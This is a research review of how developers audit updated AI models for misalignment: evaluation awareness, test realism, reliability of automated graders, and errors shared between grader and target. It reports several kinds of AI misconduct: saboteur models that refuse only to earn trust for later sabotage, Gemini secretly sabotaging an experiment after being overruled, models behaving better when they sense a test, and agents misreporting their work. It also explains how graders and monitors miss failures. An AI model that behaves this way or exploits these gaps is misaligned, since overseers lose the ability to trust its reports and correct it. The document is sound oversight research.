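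These saboteurs were an easy test because nobody had trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues suggest repeating the test with subtler sabotage and with models that recognise tests. It is still probably the best evidence on how much a human reader adds, since it used the company's real procedure and a reader who does the same job on real releases.

A second model can't adequately replace a person reading the transcripts. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent summaries of Petri transcripts, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The agent questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these runs its questions followed up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. It became better at spotting models that defer too much to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) and worse at spotting those that withhold information to protect animals (37, down from 60).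 The summaries directly described one model's tendency to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Petri was using its standard seeds, which weren't designed to cover such a wide range of behaviours.

People also have to throw out false alarms. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of four models for sabotage of safety research, a grader flagged some transcripts from several models. Souly and colleagues read a subset, and every one they read was a false positive.

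People can read the transcripts in time if they concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. Taking the top ten on each of Petri's 38 dimensions gives at most 380 transcripts for the new snapshot. At 15 minutes each, six people would need about two days, within the three days that the earlier schedule sets aside. The developer should also compare how many transcripts from each snapshot exceed a high score, since a few serious cases change that count much more than they change the average.

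### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

One of the saboteurs received a suspicious order to release a model outside the company. Its private reasoning covered whether the order was real or a test, and included the point that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and a grader who saw only the final answer would have marked this as good behaviour.

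Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the target model mentions a test without being asked. In the UK institute's scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases with reasoning on and 12.7% with it off. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 36.3% and 26.5%. These counts are a lower limit, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

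Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a conversation is a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research in which models had to tell tests from real conversations in 1,000 transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The models were surprisingly good at this, but a model's answer can be misleading. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests.

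They prefer a comparison called the realism win rate. A model compares an audit transcript with a real one and has to pick out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. The result depends on which real transcripts the researchers choose, and Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each of their two sets. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* questions how robust the measure is.

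### Does awareness change behaviour?

Models that notice a test often behave differently, though not always in the direction one would expect. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that adding a single sentence telling models they were taking an alignment test changed their judgements about war, across systems from 13 families of developers. For nine models, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. That sentence is a much stronger hint than a good audit would contain, so the result shows that models can respond to being tested, but not how much they do so in practice.

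Evidence also comes from experiments that changed Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. Researchers suppressed features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to some idea. When they suppressed features such as "fake or suspicious content", the model spoke less about being tested and misbehaved more. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, discusses these experiments, and the speaker cautioned that questions about causation remained.

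According to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, the system cards for the newer Claude models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also report more misaligned behaviour when the models were less aware of being evaluated. But it also cites studies of other models in which lower awareness went with less concerning behaviour.

Some misconduct may occur because a model thinks the situation is fictional. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to run an invented scenario in which AI researchers overrule a model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and it said more often than any other model that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it said this and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show whether suspicion affected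 its behavior.

An auditor therefore can't apply one standard correction for evaluation awareness to every model. In some cases it can't reach a conclusion at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced its suspicions so often that the tests were unreliable. (This may be another account of Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6, described above.)

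### Making the tests more realistic

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. One is the environment, such as a tool that gives implausible results or a user who writes like a machine. The other is the task itself, such as a request to weaken a safety monitor. This looks like a test however realistic the surrounding software is, because few models receive such requests in ordinary work.

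To make the test environment more realistic, the UK institute recorded the messages that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exchanges with the company's servers, and reconstructed the agent's tools and instructions for use in Petri. When the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks in this set-up, the best model could tell them from real use only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. Models could still recognise the test when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage research. Kissane and colleagues took a similar approach and gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tools and code.

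In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include specific names and places and to make opportunities for misconduct less obvious.

Dish runs the target model inside the real software of a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI). The target gets the product's own system prompt and tools, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. The auditor still plays the user and makes up the results of most tool calls, so part of the environment remains artificial. A tester can make a scenario more realistic by loading a real code repository, according to Meridian Labs' *Dish*.

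In critique refinement, another method, the target criticises each action the auditor plans, and the auditor then revises it. *Improving audit realism* tested this method and Dish.

| Change to the audit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0, rewritten seeds only | Voiced suspicion in Claude models | 21.7% lower (median) |
| Petri 2.0, realism check only | Voiced suspicion in Claude models | 37.2% lower (median) |
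| Petri 2.0, both | Voiced suspicion in Claude models | 47.3% lower (median) |
| UK institute's set-up | Sonnet 4.5's comparison with original Petri | Judged less test-like 74% of the time |
| Real prompts, tools and code | Realism win rate | Up from 4.6% to 32.8% |
| Critique refinement | Realism win rate | About tripled for three of four targets |
| Critique refinement | Voiced suspicion | About halved |
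| Dish | Realism win rate | Higher for all five targets |
| Dish | Voiced suspicion | About the same |

Despite these improvements, the win rate stayed below 50% even with Dish and critique refinement combined. High-stakes scenarios remain the hardest to disguise. Kissane and colleagues found a win rate near zero for a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down, even with their library of real material. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0%, and using the library with the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%. Improving one message at a time doesn't help much either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that a tool for writing lifelike prompts made the user's first message more convincing but not the whole conversation.

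More realistic tests don't necessarily reveal more misconduct. When Kissane and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on impossible coding tasks, making the tests more realistic made no significant difference. Critique refinement slightly raised the scores for concerning behaviour in two Claude models and lowered them in GPT-5.5. With Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably, according to Anthropic, because they overlooked the better-hidden opportunities. A developer that switched to Petri 2.0 between two checks might conclude that the new snapshot was safer, unless it also retested the old one with Petri 2.0.

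The computing power used to make audits more realistic could also be used to run longer audits with more rollbacks. In the same experiments on critique refinement, longer audits that used a similar amount of computing power found more concerning behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. They are probably the better use of computing power for a model that seldom behaves differently when tested.

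### Models that notice who is asking

In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce and their colleagues showed in *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan et al.) that models also respond to who the user is. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities, 70 from each of four groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude learned who the user was from an email address and a short note in its memory files, much as it might in normal use of Claude Code.

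The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The five identities with the largest overall effects were all safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities.

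In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The effect isn't obviously dangerous, and the tasks involved more predicting and grading than acting. But most alignment tests use invented people and companies, and Zhong and colleagues point out that such tests could miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity.

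In the main experiment, a grader found that the models' reasoning explicitly referred to a recognisable user in only 0.84% of runs and to a test in 1.5%. In the runs with Askell, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning, whereas the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. A new snapshot that voices less suspicion than the previous one may therefore be just as suspicious.

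### Why repeating a familiar test makes this worse

Test flaws that affect the old and new snapshots equally mostly cancel out when the two are compared. But if the update changes how readily the model recognizes that it is being tested, that change skews the comparison.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If the old snapshot recognises 20% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 8.2%. If the new one recognises 80%, its measured rate is 2.8%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. Even if the update had doubled the failure rate in real use to 20%, the new snapshot would score 4.8% and still look better than the old one.

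Repeating the same tests makes such a rise in recognition more likely. Petri's standard seeds are public, and Lynch and colleagues put all the transcripts from their experiments on a website. These can end up in the training data of later models, which may learn the typical tools, plots and company names. A private test set is safer, but it can also leak if the developer uses failures from one audit to train the next model. Keeping the environment fixed makes repeated runs easier to compare, but it also helps models recognise the test.

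A developer can look for this effect by running the old and new snapshots on both the permanent test set and a fresh set of private seeds. If the new snapshot does much better than the old one on the permanent set but no better on the fresh one, it has probably learned something about the tests. But fresh seeds take people time to write, and they don't help when the task itself makes the model suspect a test.

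It is easier to change what the target model is told about the test. *Language models judge war differently* recommends making this part of the experiment. The developer could run each scenario with and without a sentence saying that it is an evaluation, measure how much the sentence changes the model's behaviour, and compare that effect across the two snapshots. A larger effect in the newer snapshot would be a warning that good behaviour depends increasingly on being watched. A small effect would be harder to interpret, since the sentence adds no information for a model that already recognises every test. Telling the model that it is not being tested might help to distinguish such a model from one that behaves the same whether or not it is tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that such a statement almost eliminated the signs of awareness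 in a model built for this research. Other models may disregard the statement, especially if developers use the same sentence in every audit.

Suppressing features linked to suspicion is a more direct remedy, because it doesn't depend on fooling the model. The developer can do it to both snapshots if it finds the right features in each, but outside testers with access only to the model's normal interface can't. Critique refinement relies on honest feedback from the target model about what looks fake, which a model inclined to keep tests recognisable might not give.

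The remaining option is to examine real use, where there is no test for the model to notice. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors have to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is strongest when an updated model is rechecked before release, because the new snapshot has no users and the developer can only replay old conversations. Monitoring after release covers real use of the new snapshot, but it finds faults only after users have encountered them.

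## Automated graders compared with human reviewers

A test's result depends on the grader judging each transcript correctly, however realistic the test is. Researchers check graders by having people label the same transcripts and counting the disagreements. Some of the broadest evidence comes from joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes ran more to study testing methods, including graders, than to rank models.

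### Replies in ten languages

In February 2025, the network tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third model graded each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and people fluent in the language then labelled the same replies. The model's grades differed from the human labels on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, and 5% or less in English and three other languages.

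*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, and that differences became clear only when people reviewed the replies.

The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. One prompt named a man, gave his address and asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the reply because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse and enable the test.

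Local context also caused problems. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese replies judged them by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer tested it. A grader can't judge such a case correctly unless its instructions specify which country's law applies.

### Judging what an agent did

The network's third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Two models worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools. Some requests were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a prompt injection, or were easy to carry out unsafely, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

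Two other models graded the results. The larger one disagreed with the human annotators about 23% of the time on average, and the smaller one, which officially supports only English, about 28%. Across the languages, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for the larger model and from 23% to 41% for the smaller (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The graders were more lenient than people in most languages, though both were stricter in Mandarin. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, concludes that graders "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators" for this kind of work.

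A chatbot's reply is a single text, but an agent's record contains the task, its reasoning, every tool call, what each tool returned and a final message, and a failure can be in any of these. The grader must first decide whether the task was harmful, and both graders classed a request to move money from stolen accounts as benign. It must also decide how much of a harmful task an agent has to carry out before it counts as a failure. Human reviewers failed agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, because they had partially complied, while some graders passed them because the harm was incomplete. In one case, a grader noted that the agent had started the task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

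Graders and people disagreed more in the third exercise partly because the judgements were harder, but also because there were more failures to miss. People accepted about 79% of the replies in the second exercise but passed only about 35% of the agents' attempts in the third. A grader that missed 30% of failures and made no other mistakes would disagree with people about 6% of the time in the second exercise and 20% in the third. After feedback from the second exercise, the organisers also kept the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet in the third. If annotators had seen the verdicts before, some may have gone along with them.

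Developers can fairly easily remove one source of error by not asking the grader to work out what the test designers already know. The original instructions asked the grader to decide whether each task was malicious, and France's institute wrote a version without that question. In an audit built from seeds, the person who writes the seed can state whether the task is malicious, so the grader doesn't have to decide.

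Unreliable grading also makes odd results hard to explain. When South Korea's institute tested models of different sizes, the larger version of one model did worse on fraud than the smaller one. The researchers could not tell whether the model or the grader was responsible. A developer could have the same problem after updating a model.

### Narrower questions, better agreement

A 2026 test by Singapore and South Korea had much better results. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks that involved sensitive data. Each country's institute built its own pipeline and ran every task ten times with each agent. Both used the same grader, which was not one of the tested agents.

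The testers gave the grader between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, factual where possible, instead of asking for one overall verdict. For example, "No API keys were disclosed in any email" replaced a vaguer criterion about sensitive information. People then reviewed 10% of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's.

These percentages make the grader look slightly more reliable than it is. It marked about 81% of all criteria in South Korea's runs as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with people roughly four times in five. One error can also change the verdict on a whole run. In Singapore's sample, the grader and the reviewers differed on only 3 of 408 criteria, but they agreed on only 91.7% of complete runs. South Korea's sample had 18 differences, which could have affected as many as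 half of its 36 runs. The reviewers were checking whether the grader had applied the criteria correctly, so they may have seen its verdicts first.

The grader usually detected when an agent's account of its work was false. One agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook, but the grader found that the tool call contained no attachment.

The automated grader had more difficulty when an agent never reached the risky step. One agent was supposed to summarise a set of issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the issues' titles. The grader rated this as safe, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen the secrets. An update that makes a model less capable could therefore make it look safer. Baek and colleagues count such cases separately. For one agent in South Korea's pipeline, these cases made up 19.1%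 of the safety criteria on that country's tasks.

Narrow criteria probably explain much of the improvement since 2025, but the tasks and the grader also changed. The two pipelines were not interchangeable, despite good agreement with human reviewers. On Singapore's six tasks, the best agent met every criterion in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's pipeline and 35.0% in South Korea's.

### How far people agree with one another

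Human labels are an imperfect standard. In the second exercise, annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread the same prompt. In the third, annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a record was harmful. Some also marked difficult cases "not applicable", while others forced a pass or a fail.

*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, compares an automated grader with human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a model had fully complied with a harmful request, kappa was 0.56 between two people and 0.61 between the grader and people. On the easier question of whether it had complied at all, people agreed more with each other (0.69) than with the grader (0.57). The samples were small, with 50 replies for comparing people with each other and 140 for comparing the grader with people.

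This grader was too strict, unlike most of those in the network's exercises. It flagged 94% of the replies that people considered full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of its flags. Developers therefore can't correct for grader error by assuming that graders are always lenient.

Some newer graders do better on explicit harm. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator who could not see its verdicts labelled 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Their kappa for harmful compliance was 0.86, though this comparison used only one annotator. Claude and GPT-4o agreed on 95.2% of a separate sample, but their kappa was only 0.67 because most replies were harmless and easy to agree on. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor measure of graders' reliability when failures are rare.

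The evidence for automated graders is weaker where judging a reply takes specialist knowledge. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested three frontier models as graders of mental-health conversations, using a single psychologist's judgement as the standard, and found none reliable for safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found graders generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting violent content. It measured consistency without a reference answer, so even the consistent graders could have been wrong. RAND, a US research organisation, also says graders agree poorly with experts in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, where expert grading is slow and expensive.

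### What grader errors do to a comparison

A disagreement rate lumps together two kinds of mistake that have different effects on a rerun. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable transcripts that it passes. Together they determine the failure rate that the developer sees:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

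Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and an update doubles the true failure rate from 1% to 2%. The share of transcripts it flags rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%. Most of these flags are false alarms, because nearly all the transcripts are good and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

The table shows how many independent runs of each version a developer would need to detect this doubling, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% chance of a false alarm as in the earlier calculation.

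| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate, old snapshot | Observed rate, new snapshot | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 2,300 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.79% | 2.58% | 5,400 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.90% | 6.80% | 11,500 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 5.75% | 6.50% | 16,000 |

Raising the grader's specificity by four points helps more than raising its sensitivity by fifteen. But the developer can avoid most of the extra runs that grader errors require by having people read every flagged transcript and counting only the confirmed failures, as METR did in its search for cheating. It would then compare rates of 0.8% and 1.6%, for which about 2,900 runs per version would be enough. This works only if the grader misses the same share of failures in both versions.

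### Correcting the rate with human labels

When nobody can read every flagged transcript, the developer can estimate the true rate by turning the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same grader, an observed rate of 6.5% becomes (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 2%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. The developer estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of transcripts that both people and the grader have labelled.

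Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many labels this takes. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That may be enough for a benchmark on which models score 30% or 70%, but not for a failure rate of 1%. By their variance formula, an audit of 4,100 independent sessions with the grader above would still have a margin of about 2 percentage points either side of 1%, even with 1,000 human-labelled good transcripts. They recommend starting with a small pilot and then collecting more of whichever kind of label would reduce the uncertainty most, which is labels on good transcripts when failures are rare.

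A small error in the estimated specificity can greatly distort the corrected failure rate. If the developer believes the specificity is 0.95 when it is really 0.94, a true failure rate of 1% comes out as 2.3%, which looks like a serious decline. An error in the other direction can give a negative rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations. One of its specificity estimates rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Its labelling form also showed annotators the grader's verdict, which could have biased their labels towards it. In a rerun, annotators should label each item before seeing the verdict.

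Official guidance covers only some uses of automated graders. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on automated benchmark tests, open for comment until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the new name of the network behind the joint tests. Its guidance is to check graders against human judgements on a representative sample, whose size it doesn't specify, and to use the same grader and criteria for every model compared. It doesn't cover tests of agents, red-teaming or tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of a safety rerun.

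### When an update changes the model's style

The same grader may make different errors on each snapshot. Lee and colleagues show that labels from one set of transcripts remain valid for another with a different share of failures if the grader's errors depend only on whether a transcript is good or bad. Fiedler (2026) found that this condition can fail badly, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

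Fiedler had graders mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured their quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one subject, a correction that shared labels between the two models confidently picked the wrong one as more accurate. Two snapshots of one model are usually more alike than Qwen and Gemma, so the effect should be smaller in most reruns. (Graders may also be lenient towards models similar to themselves.)

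A change in the model's style could still hide a decline in safety. Suppose the updated model puts a warning before harmful content, the pattern that most often misled the grader in the second exercise. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 while the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed rate goes from 5.75% to 5.70%. Correcting it with the old labels gives an estimated failure rate of 0.93%, so the new snapshot seems slightly safer than the old one. Having people read every flagged transcript wouldn't reveal the decline, because they would confirm the same number of failures in both snapshots.

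The developer can find the problem only by having people label some of the new snapshot's transcripts that the grader passed. In this example, about 1.3% of those transcripts are missed failures, so a random sample of 300 has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Old labels can't replace this sample, however many the developer has.

### Labels for one rerun

These figures give a rough estimate of the time needed to check one behaviour in an audit of 4,100 sessions per snapshot. The estimate uses the grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, failure rates of 1% and 2%, and 15 minutes per transcript, as in the earlier schedule.

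| What people label | Transcripts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged in the old snapshot | 236 | 59 |
| Everything flagged in the new snapshot | 267 | 67 |
| A random 300 that the grader passed, from each snapshot | 600 | 150 |
| A second opinion on 100 of these | 100 | 25 |
| Total | 1,203 | 301 |

The earlier schedule allowed three days for reading, but six people would need a little over six, so the rerun would take about eleven working days instead of eight. If the developer has kept its labels for the old snapshot and uses the same seeds, auditor and grader, six people can label the new snapshot and give the second opinions in about three and a half days. Single replies are much quicker to label than agent sessions. At an assumed two minutes each, the whole set would take 40 hours.

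If people find no failures among 300 passed transcripts from a snapshot, up to about 1% of all the transcripts the grader passed from that snapshot could still be failures. That is as large as the change the developer is trying to detect, so even with this budget, the developer can't rule out a doubling of the failure rate that the grader mostly missed. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would take 1,500 labels per snapshot, or 750 hours for both snapshots.

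The budget also covers only one behaviour. Petri's grader scores 38 dimensions. If it had a specificity of 0.95 on each and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 86% of good transcripts on at least one dimension, and people would have to read nearly every transcript. Before paying for more labels, a developer should probably rewrite the grader's vaguest criteria as factual yes-or-no questions, since each false alarm this prevents saves a person 15 minutes in every later rerun.

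## Errors that the testing models share with the model under test

A grader's average error rate doesn't show which failures it will miss. If the target and the grader both learned that an assistant may delete old backups without asking, the grader will pass the deletion. An attacker or auditor model with the same training may never create a scenario that tests for this, because it would not classify the deletion as a failure.

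### How often two models make the same mistake

Suppose each test item depends on the answer to one question, such as whether the coding assistant may delete a certain file without approval. The target answers wrongly, and so misbehaves, on a share p₁ of the items, and the grader answers wrongly on a share p₂. Let E₁ be 1 on items where the target is wrong and 0 on the rest, and define E₂ the same way for the grader. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only where both are wrong, so its average over all items is the rate of shared error.

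The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation between the two quantities, ρ, times their standard deviations. For a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated models would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the worse model shares all of the better one's errors. At ρ = 0.3 the figure is about 2.5%.

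Suppose the target is the model with the 10% error rate and the grader is the one with the 5% error rate. Judging by its error rate alone, the grader should catch 95% of the target's failures. At ρ = 0.3 it catches only about 75%, and in the worst case 50%.

Shared errors also change the reported failure rate. The grader flags an item whenever it disagrees with the target, whichever of them is wrong. The true failure rate is 10% throughout, but the grader flags 14% of items if the errors are independent, about 10% at ρ = 0.3, and 5% in the worst case. The rate at ρ = 0.3 is close to the true one only because the grader misses a quarter of the failures and raises about as many false alarms as it misses failures.

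If an update makes the target more like its grader, the target can therefore appear to improve when it has become worse. For example, if the true failure rate rises from 10% to 13% while ρ rises from 0 to 0.3, the share of flagged items falls from 14% to about 12%.

The same correlation does more damage when failures are rare, as this table shows for a grader with a 5% error rate.

| Target's failure rate | Failures missed at ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
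|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 1% | 5% | 27% | 70% |

A grader that is wrong on 5% of items could miss every failure of a target that fails on 1%. The measurements below come from models with much higher error rates, so 0.3 may be too pessimistic for rare failures.

### Graders favour models like themselves

Most measurements of shared error use exam questions because they have known answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave 39 models 8,707 such questions, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. They calculated how similar the models were from the multiple-choice results, using a measure that counts the same wrong answer as agreement and adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Nine graders then marked the written answers right or wrong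 without an answer key.

All nine graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Some of this was deserved, because a good grader resembles other good models. But when Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. One grader, the largest Qwen 2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

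Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. These results are correlations, and testing for a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same convergence in two large sets of exam results. In one set, covering 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models.

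When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they had the same developer, by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller set, where two models each one standard deviation better than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Models from different companies can also share errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

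Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated models that were more accurate. A developer who grades a new snapshot with an older model may therefore miss improvements as well as faults.

A third experiment was closer to safety grading because it required judgement. Twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared some of these ratings with human ones. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the similarity, because a mistake in the human rating counts as an error by both models.

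### Why a different model family helped so little

Using a tester from another model family seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett and colleagues measured its effect in 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged a fixed set of claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They took each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They compared families using the probe verdicts.

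With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% of the false claims for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for same-family pairs and 0.35 for different-family pairs, but shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared mistakes ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the models' families are a poor guide to how many errors a particular pair will share.

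The formula explains why accuracy mattered more than diversity here. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims. They share 4% by chance, and a correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 points, for a total of 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family is wrong 25% of the time, the total goes back up to 9.5%. Staying within the family and using a model that is wrong only 15% of the time gives 8.1%, which is as good as changing family. (In the experiment, two families had only one model each. Both were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs, which hid some of the benefit of diversity.)

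Using a grader from a different model family than the target should matter more when both models make fewer errors. In the experiment, chance overlap accounted for about half of the shared mistakes. If the two models had error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, chance would account for only a fifth of the shared mistakes and correlation for the rest. A developer with a good grader and a well-behaved target may therefore gain more from switching to a grader from another family than these results suggest.

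Judging fixed true-or-false claims only partly resembles safety grading. The two models judged each claim separately, whereas a grader reads what the target wrote, including any excuses. Gorbett and colleagues say that errors may be more correlated in that case, but they did not test this. They also switched off reasoning in the six models that had it. Some differences favour the grader, though. A target may break a rule to finish a task even when it can identify the violation, and a grader with the same ability could catch it.

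### When a model reviews its own work

A model may recognise that an action is dangerous and still approve it after taking it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. Each model saw the same action either supplied by the user in a new conversation or in its own earlier turn. The models tended to rate it as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4 had leaked confidential documents, it sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in the original one.

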